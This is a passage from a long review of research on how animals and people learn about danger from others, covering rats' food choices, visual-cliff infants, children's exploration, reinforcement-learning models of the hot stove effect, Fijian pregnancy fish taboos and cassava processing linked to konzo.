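Monkeys can transmit calm as well as fear. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes another of Mineka and Cook's experiments, in which monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes. When they later saw a frightened one, they learned less fear than usual, or none. This is useful if the calm monkey knows that the snakes are harmless. But a monkey may also be calm because, like most laboratory-reared monkeys, it has never learned that snakes are dangerous, and an observer can't easily tell the difference.

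### Rats recommend food but do not warn

Norway rats learn from each other what to eat. In the standard experiment, a demonstrator rat eats a food that is new to an observer rat, and the two then spend time together. The observer later prefers that food to another new one. It learns this preference by smelling the food together with carbon disulfide, a substance in rats' breath, and can remember it for months.

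In *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats*, Galef, Wigmore and Kennett (1983) tested whether rats could also learn from other rats that a food is dangerous. They fed demonstrators a new diet and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Observers met the sick rats immediately afterwards but did not avoid the diet.

The observers had the information they needed. Rats can tell what a demonstrator has eaten. Galef and his colleagues also showed that rats can learn to avoid a food they have smelled only on another rat, if they then become sick themselves. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, rats that had drunk a liquid while caged with a poisoned partner later avoided that liquid. So a rat can learn from another rat's sickness to avoid what it has just drunk itself, but apparently not to avoid what the sick rat ate.

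A single failure to find an effect is weak evidence, and Kuan and Colwill (1997) later reported that rats could transmit an aversion. *Demonstration of a socially transmitted flavor aversion in rats* (Galef and Whiskin, 2000) tested this with a more direct comparison. Each observer spent 15 minutes with two demonstrators, one that had eaten cinnamon-flavoured food and one that had eaten cocoa-flavoured food. The experimenters had made one demonstrator sick, and then gave the observer 22 hours to choose between the foods. If illness served as a warning, observers should have eaten less cinnamon when the cinnamon eater was sick. In all three experiments, they ate as much cinnamon when the cinnamon eater was sick as when the cocoa eater was.

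*Avoidance of potentially harmful food cannot be socially transmitted between rats* found that observer rats that met a demonstrator sick from lithium chloride came to prefer the smell of what it had eaten, rather than avoid it. The same happened when the demonstrator was under anaesthetic. The smell of food on a demonstrator's breath seems to make observers prefer it, whatever state the demonstrator is in.

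How dangerous it is for a rat to copy another rat's choice of food depends on how deadly the poison is. Suppose that 100 rats each try a different new food, and that 10 of the foods are poisonous. If the poison kills nine of the ten rats that eat it before they meet anyone, 91 rats are left and only one of them smells of poison. An observer that copies one of the 91 at random has about a 1% risk of choosing a poisonous food, compared with 10% if it had picked one of the foods itself. The observer is protected even if it can't recognise a sick rat, because most of the rats that ate poison died before it could copy them.

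If the poison kills only one in ten, 99 rats are left and nine of them smell of poison. The risk from copying is then about 9%, hardly better than choosing at random, and noticing illness would help a great deal. The experiments matched this second case, because the demonstrators survived. In nature, the rats' rule may work well enough against fast, deadly poisons. A rat that keeps to foods it has smelled on others also has less need to try unknown ones. The parental learners in Lindström and colleagues' simulation were protected in much the same way, because they too learned only from survivors.

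### Birds that learn from another's disgust

Some birds learn which foods to avoid by watching other birds. In 2018 Rose Thorogood, Hanna Kokko and Johanna Mappes showed great tits a video of another great tit tasting a bitter, conspicuously marked artificial prey. The filmed bird shook its head and wiped its beak, as tits do after tasting something unpleasant. Tits that saw the video later ate fewer of the marked prey than tits that had not. In later experiments by the same research group, great tits and blue tits also learned from videos of each other's species.

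Red-winged blackbirds can also learn to avoid an unpalatable food after seeing another react to it once, and day-old chicks have a comparable ability. So the failure in rats is not a general limit on what animals can learn socially.

Timing may explain the difference. A tit reacts within seconds, while the prey is still in its beak or at its feet, so an observer sees the food and the disgust together. A rat usually becomes sick some time after a meal and may have eaten several things by then. The cinnamon and cocoa experiments removed that ambiguity, but the rats still learned no aversion, so timing could at most explain why rats never evolved the ability.

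The tits also warn each other about a mild harm. A demonstrator that tastes something bitter survives and can react, and an observer that doesn't learn from the reaction can taste the food itself with little harm. These experiments therefore don't show that birds could warn each other about a food that kills hours after it is eaten.

### When animals copy

The costly-information argument predicts that animals should rely more on others when trying things themselves is dangerous. Michael Webster and Kevin Laland tested this with European minnows that had to choose where to feed. They gave the fish reliable knowledge of their own about the feeding places and also let them see where other minnows fed. Despite this knowledge, the fish relied more on what the others did when a model predator was present. Without the predator, they had little reason to give up what they already knew.

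In *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues (2026) asked whether a population that has evolved under predation copies more even when it is safe. Comparing wild guppies would not settle this, because streams with more predators also differ in light, food and the number of guppies. The researchers therefore used laboratory lines. For three generations, they bred some lines from the roughly 19% of fish that survived a hunting predator. Fish in the control lines saw and smelled the predator, but it couldn't reach them.

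The researchers then tested 50 female offspring, none of which had ever met a predator. Each fish had to learn which of two discs, black or blue, it could push aside to reach food. Before every trial, it watched a video of a demonstrator taking food from either the right colour or the wrong one. To pass, a fish had to choose correctly seven times in a row within 50 trials.

In the control lines, fish with a wrong demonstrator needed about 1.8 times as many trials as fish with a right one. In the predation lines, the demonstrator made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted the reverse. They suggest that fish from the predation lines may pay less attention to others or discard false information more quickly.

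The result is less firm than it looks because the comparison covers only the 38 fish that learned the task. Four of the 13 control fish with a right demonstrator never learned it and were excluded, while all 11 with a wrong demonstrator learned it. Counting those four as very slow learners could have made the gap much smaller. On the first trial, when the fish had only the video to go on, neither line showed significant copying. Vila-Pouca and colleagues also note that earlier researchers saw the opposite pattern in wild guppies from one Trinidadian river. Fish from dangerous waters seemed to prefer feeding places that others had used, and fish from safer waters avoided them.

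The minnow and guppy results are compatible. The minnows faced an apparent threat when they chose, whereas the guppies chose between two discs in a safe tank, where a mistake wasted little more than time. Animals may copy more when danger is present even if they have not evolved to copy more in general.

Copying can also preserve a bad habit. In another experiment that Vila-Pouca and colleagues describe, researchers trained guppies to take a long route to food instead of a shorter one, then gradually replaced them with untrained fish. The group still used the long route after the last trained fish had gone. Newcomers that swam with such a group learned the short route more slowly than fish that had no others to follow. The longer route only wastes energy in a tank, but it could be fatal in a river with predators.

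### From the laboratory to the wild

Most of these experiments measure an animal's behavior in a cage or tank, not whether it lives longer. A monkey that hesitates to reach over a toy snake loses a piece of food. In a forest, the same hesitation might save its life, or just make it miss a meal if the snake is harmless.

Debra Shier and Donald Owings tested survival directly in a 2007 study of black-tailed prairie dogs, burrowing rodents of the North American plains. They trained inexperienced juveniles, some with an experienced adult and some without, using predators such as a ferret and a rattlesnake. Juveniles trained with an adult became more wary of the predators than the others did, and more of them were alive a year after release into the wild. They survived about as well as juveniles raised in the wild.

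Because both groups met the predators during training, the difference in survival must come from the adult's presence. The number of survivors doesn't show what the juveniles learned from the adult. They may have learned which animals to fear, how to respond to them, or to be more watchful in general.

In the laboratory, guppies from streams with few predators also defended themselves better against a model predator after spending time with guppies from dangerous streams. The benefit probably differs between species. Griffin, in *Social learning about predators*, suggests that animals learn faster and more lastingly in species whose alarm behaviour reliably signals a serious threat. If so, conservationists who train animals before release could expect the best results with species that seldom raise false alarms. In species that often raise them, a young animal that learned from every alarm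 would spend much of its time hiding from harmless things.

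## Experiments with infants, children and adults

Shier and Owings counted how many of their prairie dogs were alive a year after release, but for ethical reasons no participant in an experiment on people faces a real catastrophe. A bad choice leads to a fall into an adult's arms, the loss of a few stickers or cents, or a brief electric shock. The results therefore show how people weigh advice against their own judgement when mistakes do little harm. People may copy more when a mistake could kill them, as minnows did near a model predator, but experimenters cannot test this directly.

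### A mother's face at the edge of a drop

In the classic experiment, published in 1985, James Sorce and three colleagues placed 12-month-old crawling infants at the edge of an apparent 30 cm drop covered with safety glass. Each infant's mother stood silently on the far side and held one facial expression. Within two minutes, 74% of infants crossed when their mother looked joyful and 73% when she looked interested, compared with 11% when she looked angry and none when she looked fearful.

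The infants seem to have relied on their mothers' faces only when unsure. When the researchers reduced the drop to a few centimetres, nearly 75% never looked to their mothers, according to *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching module from I-LABS at the University of Washington. Those who did look, and saw fear, crossed anyway.

Later results were less clear. *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008) describes a 1987 experiment with a slightly smaller drop, in which 63% of infants stayed put even when their mothers looked happy. It also describes a 2004 experiment in which infants took 215 seconds on average to cross towards a happy face, which would have counted as a refusal under the two-minute limit used in 1985.

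The glass causes a further problem. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) point out in *Decisions at the Brink* that 11 of the 17 infants in the fear group moved out over the edge before turning back. The fearful face stopped the group from reaching the far side, but without the glass, those 11 would have fallen.

### Advice on safe, uncertain and risky slopes

Tamis-LeMonda and her colleagues built a carpeted walkway, without glass, whose middle section tilted. They first found the steepest slope that each of 24 infants, all 18 months old, could usually walk down. This limit ranged from 12° to 40°, so some infants could easily walk down slopes that were impossible for others. The mothers then sat at the far end. On some trials they urged the infant to walk, and on others they warned the infant as if the slope were a sheet of ice. An experimenter walked alongside to catch any infant who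 fell.

On slopes at the limit of their ability, infants tried to walk on 74% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 27% when their mothers discouraged them. On slopes 10° shallower or 10° steeper, the advice made no significant difference. Whatever their mothers said, infants nearly always walked down a 4° slope and almost never tried a 50° one. No infant obeyed on every slope, and four ignored their mothers throughout.

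Plaut and colleagues want an artificial learner to behave similarly, acting alone in familiar situations and relying on an adviser in unfamiliar ones. The infants also adjusted when their own abilities changed. Karasik and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds wearing slippery Teflon-soled shoes followed their mothers' advice even on slopes of 15° or less, which they would normally have judged for themselves.

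### Infants who do not know that they need help

These 18-month-olds had been walking for nearly six months on average. In *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (2008), Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested 12-month-olds who were either experienced crawlers or new walkers on the same kind of walkway. The crawlers refused risky slopes whatever their mothers said, while the new walkers often stepped over the edge.

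Karasik and colleagues found the same with real drops of up to 90 cm, again with an experimenter ready to catch the infants. Their ten new walkers had been walking for about six weeks. The table gives the share of trials on which infants tried to walk.

| Infants and obstacle | Mother encouraged | Mother discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month-olds, slope at their limit | 74% | 27% |
| New walkers, 50° slope | 75% | More than 50% |
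| New walkers, drop 6 cm beyond their limit | 55% | 64% |
| New walkers, 90 cm drop | 45% | 30% |

Infants in every group noticed the warnings, since they hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them. But many of the new walkers then went ahead anyway. Karasik and colleagues suggest that these infants did not realise they didn't know what to do. If they had, they would have relied on their mothers at every height.

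The new walkers also had about three and a half months of crawling experience. Infants who still crawled judged drops well after that much practice, but the new walkers did not carry that caution over to walking. Walking had made familiar edges dangerous again, and the infants showed no sign of noticing. Good advice is not enough to protect a learner in this state, and someone has to stand close enough to catch the learner.

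Infants in these experiments may have been reckless because they expected to be rescued. Karasik and colleagues think this unlikely, because infants who come back for repeated sessions on slopes become more cautious. But the samples are small, and nearly all the families were educated and middle-class.

### What children infer from a lesson

Older children can learn from explicit teaching, but it can also limit their exploration. In 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. An experimenter deliberately showed some children one function, a squeak. With others, the experimenter seemed to set off the squeak by accident or ended the lesson early. According to the summary in *Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022), children who had learned one function from a teacher explored less and discovered fewer of the others.

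The children's inference was reasonable. A helpful teacher who knew of other functions would presumably have shown them, so a complete lesson about one function suggests that there are no more. An accident or an interrupted lesson doesn't support that inference. A child who explores a toy less as a result may miss a light or a tune, but exploring a cupboard full of cleaning products less might prevent an injury.

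Children also copy steps they can see are useless. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children aged three and four and chimpanzees watched someone open a puzzle box. When the box was transparent and they could see that one of the actions did nothing, the chimpanzees skipped it but the children copied it. Gelpi and Buchsbaum argue that this habit helps people pass on procedures that nobody fully understands. It would also protect a learner who cannot tell which steps in preparing a food remove the poison.

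Children sometimes follow a confident adviser despite seeing some contrary evidence. In a study that Gelpi and Buchsbaum describe, four-year-olds heard a person say which of two blocks worked better on a machine, and then saw the other block work more often. The children chose the recommended block about half the time if the person had claimed to know, but almost never if the person had admitted to guessing.

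### Children who pay to find out

*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2021) used a game in which exploring risked a loss. Players saw 16 blocks, one at a time, and decided whether to put each on a machine. A good block earned one star or sticker, and a bad one lost two. The blocks were black or white and spotted or striped, and only one combination was bad, such as white with stripes.

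The game contains what Liquin and Gopnik call a learning trap. It is milder than the traps discussed so far, because the player can leave it at any time. Someone who loses two stars on a white striped block may conclude that all white blocks are bad, and so avoid white spotted blocks and never find out that they are good. In the first experiment, 69% of adults ended up with a simple rule of this kind, and only 10% found the correct one.

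Liquin and Gopnik then compared 64 children aged four to seven with 45 adults. On the first four blocks, players guessed whether each block was good. Children and adults made similar guesses but acted on them differently. The estimated chance of trying a block they expected to be bad was 76% for four- and five-year-olds, 28% for six- and seven-year-olds, and 6% for adults. Nearly all the children knew that they would lose two stickers for trying a bad block.

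The children were more likely than the adults to learn the correct rule. The evidence they gathered partly explains the difference, because players of any age who tried more blocks learned more. In a further experiment, children and adults who saw the kind of evidence the other group usually produced reached the other group's conclusions.

The younger children earned fewer rewards while gaining this knowledge. Everyone began with four stars or stickers. A player who tried every block would finish with 8, one who followed a simple wrong rule from the start with 12, and one who knew the correct rule from the start with 16. Four- and five-year-olds finished with 8.75 on average, six- and seven-year-olds with 10.5, and adults with 11.2. A player who knows the correct rule earns one extra star for every four blocks, so the youngest group would have needed about ten more blocks to catch up with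 adults who kept to a wrong rule. This assumes the children would have applied what they had learned, which they did less efficiently than adults.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because adults played online for two cents a star, while children played in person for stickers and had the blocks they had tried sorted in front of them as a reminder. The children's advantage was also no longer statistically significant when they had to classify blocks of a new colour.

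### Whether adult care makes exploration affordable

A forager who ate three-quarters of the mushrooms they believed to be bad would soon die. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that children can take such risks because adults feed and protect them. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, while children in foraging societies take until at least 15. In Gopnik's view, people use this long protected period to explore widely, and as adults they use what they learned. The child who makes the effort to explore and the adult who benefits are the same person, so neither can take advantage of the other.

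Across many species, longer immaturity goes with more parental care, larger brains and more reliance on learning. This pattern fits Gopnik's argument, but it also fits other explanations. A long childhood may exist mainly to give children time to learn their culture's skills, or simply because a large brain takes a long time to grow.

In *Caregiver presence promotes judgements of exploration*, Dahmani, Amir and colleagues (2024) asked 87 children aged four to eight to predict whether a child in a story would choose something familiar or something new, such as a short slide or a tall one. The children predicted the new option about 22 percentage points more often when the character's parent was there than when the character was alone. Adults made the same kind of prediction. These predictions do not show what children do themselves.

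Dahmani and colleagues cite research in which children with less predictable lives explored less, even when this earned them lower rewards. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Nim Tottenham and colleagues, in which preschoolers who learned to associate something with an unpleasant event were more likely to approach it later if a parent had been present while they learned. A parent's presence may therefore make children less likely to avoid things linked to a bad experience, as well as encourage them to try new things, which is safe only as long as the parent stays nearby.

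Company of any kind may have some of this effect. Garg, Deng and Mobbs (2026) note in *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups* that people looking for rewards under threat pay less attention to the threat when they are in a group. A direct test of Gopnik's view would have to compare children whose carer can prevent harm with children whose carer is merely present, and record how much the children explore and how much harm they suffer as a result. Care need not mean removing every hazard, since young children in some small-scale societies handle knives.

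### Learning from another person's shocks

Adults can learn what to fear without being hurt. In 2004, Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared people who received electric shocks while looking at a particular face, people who watched someone else receive them, and people who were only told about them. All three groups later sweated slightly more when they saw that face. When the faces appeared too briefly for people to notice consciously, those who had received the shocks or watched someone else receive them still reacted, but those who had only been told about them did not.

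In 2014, Ida Selbing, Björn Lindström and Olsson tested whether a demonstrator's skill affects how much an observer benefits. Participants chose repeatedly between two options and tried to avoid shocks. Some could watch a demonstrator who learned the task quickly, and others a demonstrator who chose at random. When participants saw the demonstrator's choices but not the resulting shocks, they did better than on their own only if the demonstrator was skilled. When they also saw which choices led to shocks, they benefited from either demonstrator.

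An observer who can see the consequences of others' choices doesn't need an expert to learn from. A clumsy forager who falls ill after eating a white mushroom teaches the observer as much as a careful one would. An observer who sees only the choices has to judge whom to trust, and the participants did this by imitating the skilled demonstrator more as the task went on.

### The hot stove effect

Bad experiences can also make people too cautious, just as the animals in Goumas and colleagues' simulation kept fleeing after most humans had stopped being dangerous. This hot stove effect is named after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

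Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, study the effect with two options. The safe option always pays 1 point. The variable option pays 1.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose a learner begins by valuing both options at 1 and moves its estimate halfway towards each payoff it receives. It tries the variable option and gets 0, a payoff that low occurring only about one time in 15. Its estimate drops to 0.5. If it always takes the option with the higher estimate, it will choose the safe option from then on. Its estimate of the variable option is a full point too low, and it can't correct this without trying that option again. Over the next 150 rounds, the learner can expect to miss about 75 points.

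An error caused by good luck is less likely to last. If the first payoff had been 3, the learner's estimate would have risen to 2, which is too high. But the learner would have kept choosing the variable option, and later payoffs would have brought the estimate down.

Occasional exploration helps, though often slowly. In the model, the learner sometimes takes the option it values less, but does so less often when the gap between its estimates is larger or a parameter β is higher. With β at 7, the unlucky learner has a 3% chance per round of trying the variable option again, so it waits about 34 rounds on average. In this task, learners come to prefer the safe option in the long run if α × (β + 1) is greater than 2, where α is the fraction of the distance that an estimate moves toward each new payoff. For the learner in the example, α is 0.5 and the product is 4. If α were 0.1, the product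 would be 0.8 and the learner would come to prefer the better option, because no single payoff could change its estimate so much.

### When copying corrects the error

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier then let learners see what others in their group chose, but not what they earned. Each learner's chance of choosing an option is a weighted average of its own preference and the option's popularity, where the weight on popularity is called the copying weight. A second parameter sets how strongly the learner favours the majority.

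Copying can make an unlucky learner explore more even when most of the group has retreated to the safe option, because the group may still choose the variable option more often than the learner would alone. Suppose that seven of ten learners chose the safe option in the last round and three chose the variable one. If the unlucky learner has a copying weight of 0.3 and copies in proportion to popularity, its chance of trying the variable option again is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 11%. It now waits about nine rounds instead of 34.

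When a learner returns to the variable option and has better luck, that option becomes more popular, which draws others back. Once most of the group prefers it, a tendency to follow the majority strengthens that preference. But if learners copy too heavily and favour the majority too strongly, the group can settle on either option, depending on where most members started.

To test the model, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier analysed the choices of 585 people who played online, 185 alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. A variable option was better on average in three versions of the task and worse in the fourth. In those three versions, people in groups who relied more on others' choices took the variable option more often, as the model predicts. But most people still favoured safe options, and simply being in a group made no clear difference.

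One reason is that people copied little, with an average copying weight between 8% and 12%, which was too low for the variable option to gain much from its own popularity. Most people also changed their estimates slowly, so they suffered little from the hot stove effect and had less to gain from a correction. The task never changed, so they could learn enough by themselves. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier expect stronger effects where conditions keep changing. They inferred each person's copying weight from that person's choices instead of assigning it, so the link between copying and risk-taking is a correlation within a fitted model.

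Copying also made people somewhat more willing to take the variable option when it was the worse one. That is a minor loss in a game played for points. But if the variable option were a mushroom that occasionally kills, a learner would be right to avoid it after one bad stomach ache, and seeing neighbours eat it could persuade the learner to try it again. Participants in Selbing's experiment were better protected when they could see the consequences of others' choices as well as the choices themselves.

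### Received theories change where people search

People pass on explanations as well as choices. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements. Speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on whether the wheel is balanced. Four groups of 40 received a theory from an earlier participant. The theory was correct for one group, half right in different ways for two others, and misleading for the fourth. A fifth group received no theory. Everyone then had five paid trials and saw the wheel's speed after each.

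The theories changed the kind of arrangement people tried but did not reduce the amount of exploration. People without a theory tried an average of 4.75 different arrangements in their five trials, and the other groups tried about as many. People whose theory concerned the wheel's balance tried about four times as many unbalanced wheels as balanced ones, while those with the misleading theory tried about twice as many balanced wheels as unbalanced ones.

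Searching this way tended to preserve whatever theory people had started with. After the trials, 45% of those who had received the correct theory stated it, and 30% of those who had received the misleading theory stated that one. Nobody in the group that had worked alone stated either theory. Before the trials, people had been about as willing to change their wheel in response to the misleading theory as to the correct one.

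Bonawitz's preschoolers explored less after a lesson, but they had no reason to continue once they knew how the toy worked. The adults did have a reason, since they had five trials and earned more for a faster wheel. When people have a reason to keep trying, a theory learned from others mainly determines which possibilities they test. A forager with a false theory about mushrooms could therefore experiment just as much but mostly with poisonous kinds, whereas a true theory could keep the experiments to edible ones.

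## Field studies and historical cases

Participants who inherited a misleading theory about the wheel lost at most a little money. Outside the laboratory, people inherit rules about foods that can paralyse a child or harm a fetus. Field researchers can observe such rules in use but can't assign them at random, and they usually arrive generations after a rule began.

### Fish that Fijian women avoid

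Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins, which are made by a microscopic organism that lives among seaweed. The toxins build up as bigger fish eat smaller ones, so large predators carry the most. Victims vomit, ache all over and often feel cold water as burning. Death is rare, but the toxins can harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58% remembered at least one poisoning.

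A cook can't tell a poisonous moray eel from a harmless one. Most are harmless and villagers prize them, but about nine in ten women avoid moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle during pregnancy. Henrich and Henrich had included these five animals on their 17-item food checklist because of their toxicity. Five items picked at random from the list would match these five once in 6,188 tries on average. The match is less surprising if many women simply avoid big fish, but it is very unlikely to be chance.

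Henrich and Henrich then asked 75 women, who had had 269 pregnancies between them, when they had suffered fish poisoning.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Poisonings per 100 women per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 |
| Whole pregnancy | 4.3 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 |

The paper's main figures are falls in the poisoning rate of 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. The 30% matches the last 28 weeks of pregnancy. The fall over the whole pregnancy is 39%, because many women find all fish disgusting in the first three months, whether or not it is taboo. On average, these women spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos explain the whole difference in rates, they prevent roughly one poisoning for every four women.

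The figures rely on memory, and nearly every woman keeps the taboos, so there was no group of violators to compare. Henrich and Henrich concede that something about pregnancy or breastfeeding other than the taboos may lower the rate. A general loss of appetite for fish is an unlikely explanation, since 97% of the women reported craving fish.

### What the women know about the taboo

Almost nobody learned the taboos by trial. In *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich report that 77% of women named their mother as a source, 61% a grandmother and 37% a mother-in-law. Only 4% mentioned their own experience, and all of them also named other people. In two of the villages, 23% had also learned from "wise women", whom neighbours respect for their knowledge of birth and medicinal plants.

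The women agreed about which fish to avoid but not about why. Some said that shark gives a baby rough skin, or that moray eel gives it smelly joints. Others did not know, or expected nothing to happen. Few could state the biological reason, but Henrich and Henrich give no count.

The women had some reason to follow the rule. When listing forbidden foods from memory, 80% named "poison fish" or "big fish" as a category, and villagers know that poison fish make adults ill, which is a sensible reason to avoid them while pregnant. Sharks and turtles are better evidence that people follow a rule without knowing the reason for it, because villagers avoid them in pregnancy but don't class them as poison fish. Also, 68% of mothers could name a case in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, though many told the same few stories and it was often unclear who had witnessed the harm.

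A Fijian woman can learn to avoid the fish just from her mother forbidding it and her neighbours scolding her if she eats it anyway, whereas in the simulation a warning about a deadly option spread only if a witness survived to pass it on.

### How cassava becomes safe to eat

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root. Price (1992) summarises a booklet by the physician Hans Rosling, who disliked the statement that cassava contains cyanide. Bitter cassava contains linamarin, in which the cyanide is bound to a sugar. Pure hydrogen cyanide would be easy to remove, because it escapes as a gas.

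When a cassava root's cells break, an enzyme splits the sugar off linamarin, leaving a cyanohydrin that decays and releases hydrogen cyanide. Mayambu's *Cassava processing, dietary cyanide exposure and Konzo in Zaire* (1993) reports a village experiment which found that removing the linamarin depends on how completely the cells break down while the root is still moist, and removing the cyanohydrin depends on how completely the root dries before it is pounded into flour. Roots that are soaked well but not dried fully therefore still produce poisonous flour.

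Methods of processing cassava differ between continents. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. Grating breaks the cells. They boil the liquid into a drink and let the starch and fibre sit for two more days before baking them. According to the agricultural organisation ECHO, many people in Africa soak the roots until they ferment, then peel them and dry them in the sun for two to five days.

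Joseph Henrich made the Tukanoan method of detoxifying cassava famous in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, which the essay *Tradition is smarter than you are* quotes at length. The method takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea. A mother who decided that bitterness was the whole problem could drop the other steps and see her family do well for years. Chronic cyanide poisoning would come later, and she would have little reason to connect it with the change.

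### Konzo and the shortened soak

Konzo is the best-documented result of leaving out steps in cassava processing. It paralyses the legs suddenly and permanently, mostly in children and young women. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, link it to a diet of badly processed bitter cassava with too little protein. They found 6,788 cases in papers published up to 2009, while unofficial reports suggest at least 100,000 by 2000.

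In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling (1992) compared an affected region of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo with an unaffected neighbour. Women in the affected region soaked the roots for only one night when they were in a hurry to sell, while women in the other region kept strictly to four nights.

A shorter soak is only part of the cause. Mlingi, Assey and colleagues (1993), in *Determinants of cyanide exposure from cassava in a konzo-affected population*, compared two villages in Tanzania. Food shortage had led people in both to shorten their processing, but only one village had konzo, and intensive trade in cassava had shortened processing further in that village. Diet also matters, since the body uses sulphur from protein to make cyanide harmless. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes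 three outbreaks in which people of the same ethnic group who lived only 5 km away but ate more fish or meat had almost no konzo.

All this makes the cause hard for a family to find. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* reports that between 1% and 5% of people in affected areas usually have konzo. If 3% had it and cases fell at random, 83% of six-person households would have none. Most families that took the shortcut would see no harm from it, and a mother whose child fell ill could point to neighbours who cooked the same way and stayed well. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that children in konzo areas can show reduced mental abilities even without the disease, and this damage is harder still to see.

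Visible cases of konzo change how people prepare cassava. Health workers have taught women to wet cassava flour and spread it out so that the cyanide escapes before cooking. Banea, Nahimana and colleagues found in *Control of konzo in DRC using the wetting method on cassava flour* that this brought the cyanide in flour below 10 parts per million, a level generally considered safe, in the largest of four affected Congolese villages. Between 68% and 94% of households in Congolese villages took up the method. In two Mozambican villages with past outbreaks but few or no new cases, only 30% to 40% did, and in a third even fewer. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* attributes the difference to women having little incentive when nobody is falling ill. The next drought could bring the disease back, and a village that waits for new cases before adopting the method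 will be too late to protect some of its children.

Henrich treats Africa as a natural experiment because Portuguese traders brought the plant from South America without the methods for making it safe. That may explain why some places still lack good methods, but it doesn't explain these outbreaks, in which women had inherited a method that worked and gave it up because they were hungry or needed the money.

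### Nardoo at Cooper Creek

In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, on their way back from crossing the continent. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose hard spore cases yield a flour. The explorers later found the plant themselves, gathered the spore cases and pounded them.

Wills recorded in his journal that the men ate four to five pounds of nardoo a day between them and kept getting weaker. He wrote that he relished it but it seemed to give them no nourishment. He and Burke died around the end of June, after about six weeks of gathering it. King went to the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived in September.

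In 1994, John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed that the explorers had died of beriberi, a disease caused by lack of vitamin B1. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys this vitamin. Aboriginal methods of preparation, such as roasting the spore cases and grinding them with plenty of water, probably limit the enzyme's effect. On this account, the explorers adopted the food without all the steps that made it safer to eat.

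This fits Wills's description of weakness and wasted limbs despite a full stomach. But no doctor examined the men, and they were also exhausted and short of fat, protein and fresh food, so hunger and scurvy could have caused much of the decline. King's survival doesn't identify the cause either, because the Yandruwandha gave him fish as well as properly prepared nardoo. The journal does establish that the men failed to live on a food they could see others living on. The Yandruwandha were the people best able to correct them, but Burke had fired over the head of a man who took some oilcloth, and by the time the three depended on nardoo alone, there was often nobody nearby to ask.

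### Small children with knives

Many parents let toddlers handle knives, which counts against the idea that people survive childhood because adults steer them away from danger. *Playing With Knives* (Lancy, 2016) collects reports of this from anthropologists, who were often alarmed by what they saw. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, adults may let an infant suck on a sharp knife until they need it themselves. A Pirahã mother in the Amazon picked up a nine-inch kitchen knife that her toddler had dropped and handed it back. An Aka parent in Central Africa disliked seeing children play with machetes but didn't stop them, reasoning that a child who sees its own blood will decide to stop.

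Many of the parents think it wrong to impose their will on anyone, even a child, or believe that children learn best by handling things themselves. In a shorter piece for Cambridge University Press, Lancy adds that mothers often give a more resigned reason, which is that you can't really stop children from doing what they are set on doing.

Adults in these societies still restrict children's exploration in some ways. In many of them, infants who cannot yet walk spend much of their time swaddled, strapped to a cradleboard or tied to their mother's body. Chewong parents in Malaysia may give a child an old, blunt knife, and Aka parents may make small versions of tools. Tsimané men in Bolivia are reluctant to take young children hunting, partly because of the dangers. Children also spend hours watching skilled adults and slightly older children use the same tools, so they are not exploring alone.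 Hardly anyone, though, gives them deliberate lessons like those that experimenters gave preschoolers.

Nobody seems to know how many children get hurt. One anthropologist who lived with the Maniq, forest foragers, never saw a child injured by a knife. Another, on Vanatinai Island in the South Pacific, met a four-year-old girl who had accidentally cut off parts of several fingers. Lancy draws on accounts of several hundred societies, but he selects cases to illustrate a pattern and doesn't count how many societies forbid what these parents allow. The reports show that parents tolerate the risk, but without injury rates they don't show that the risk is small.

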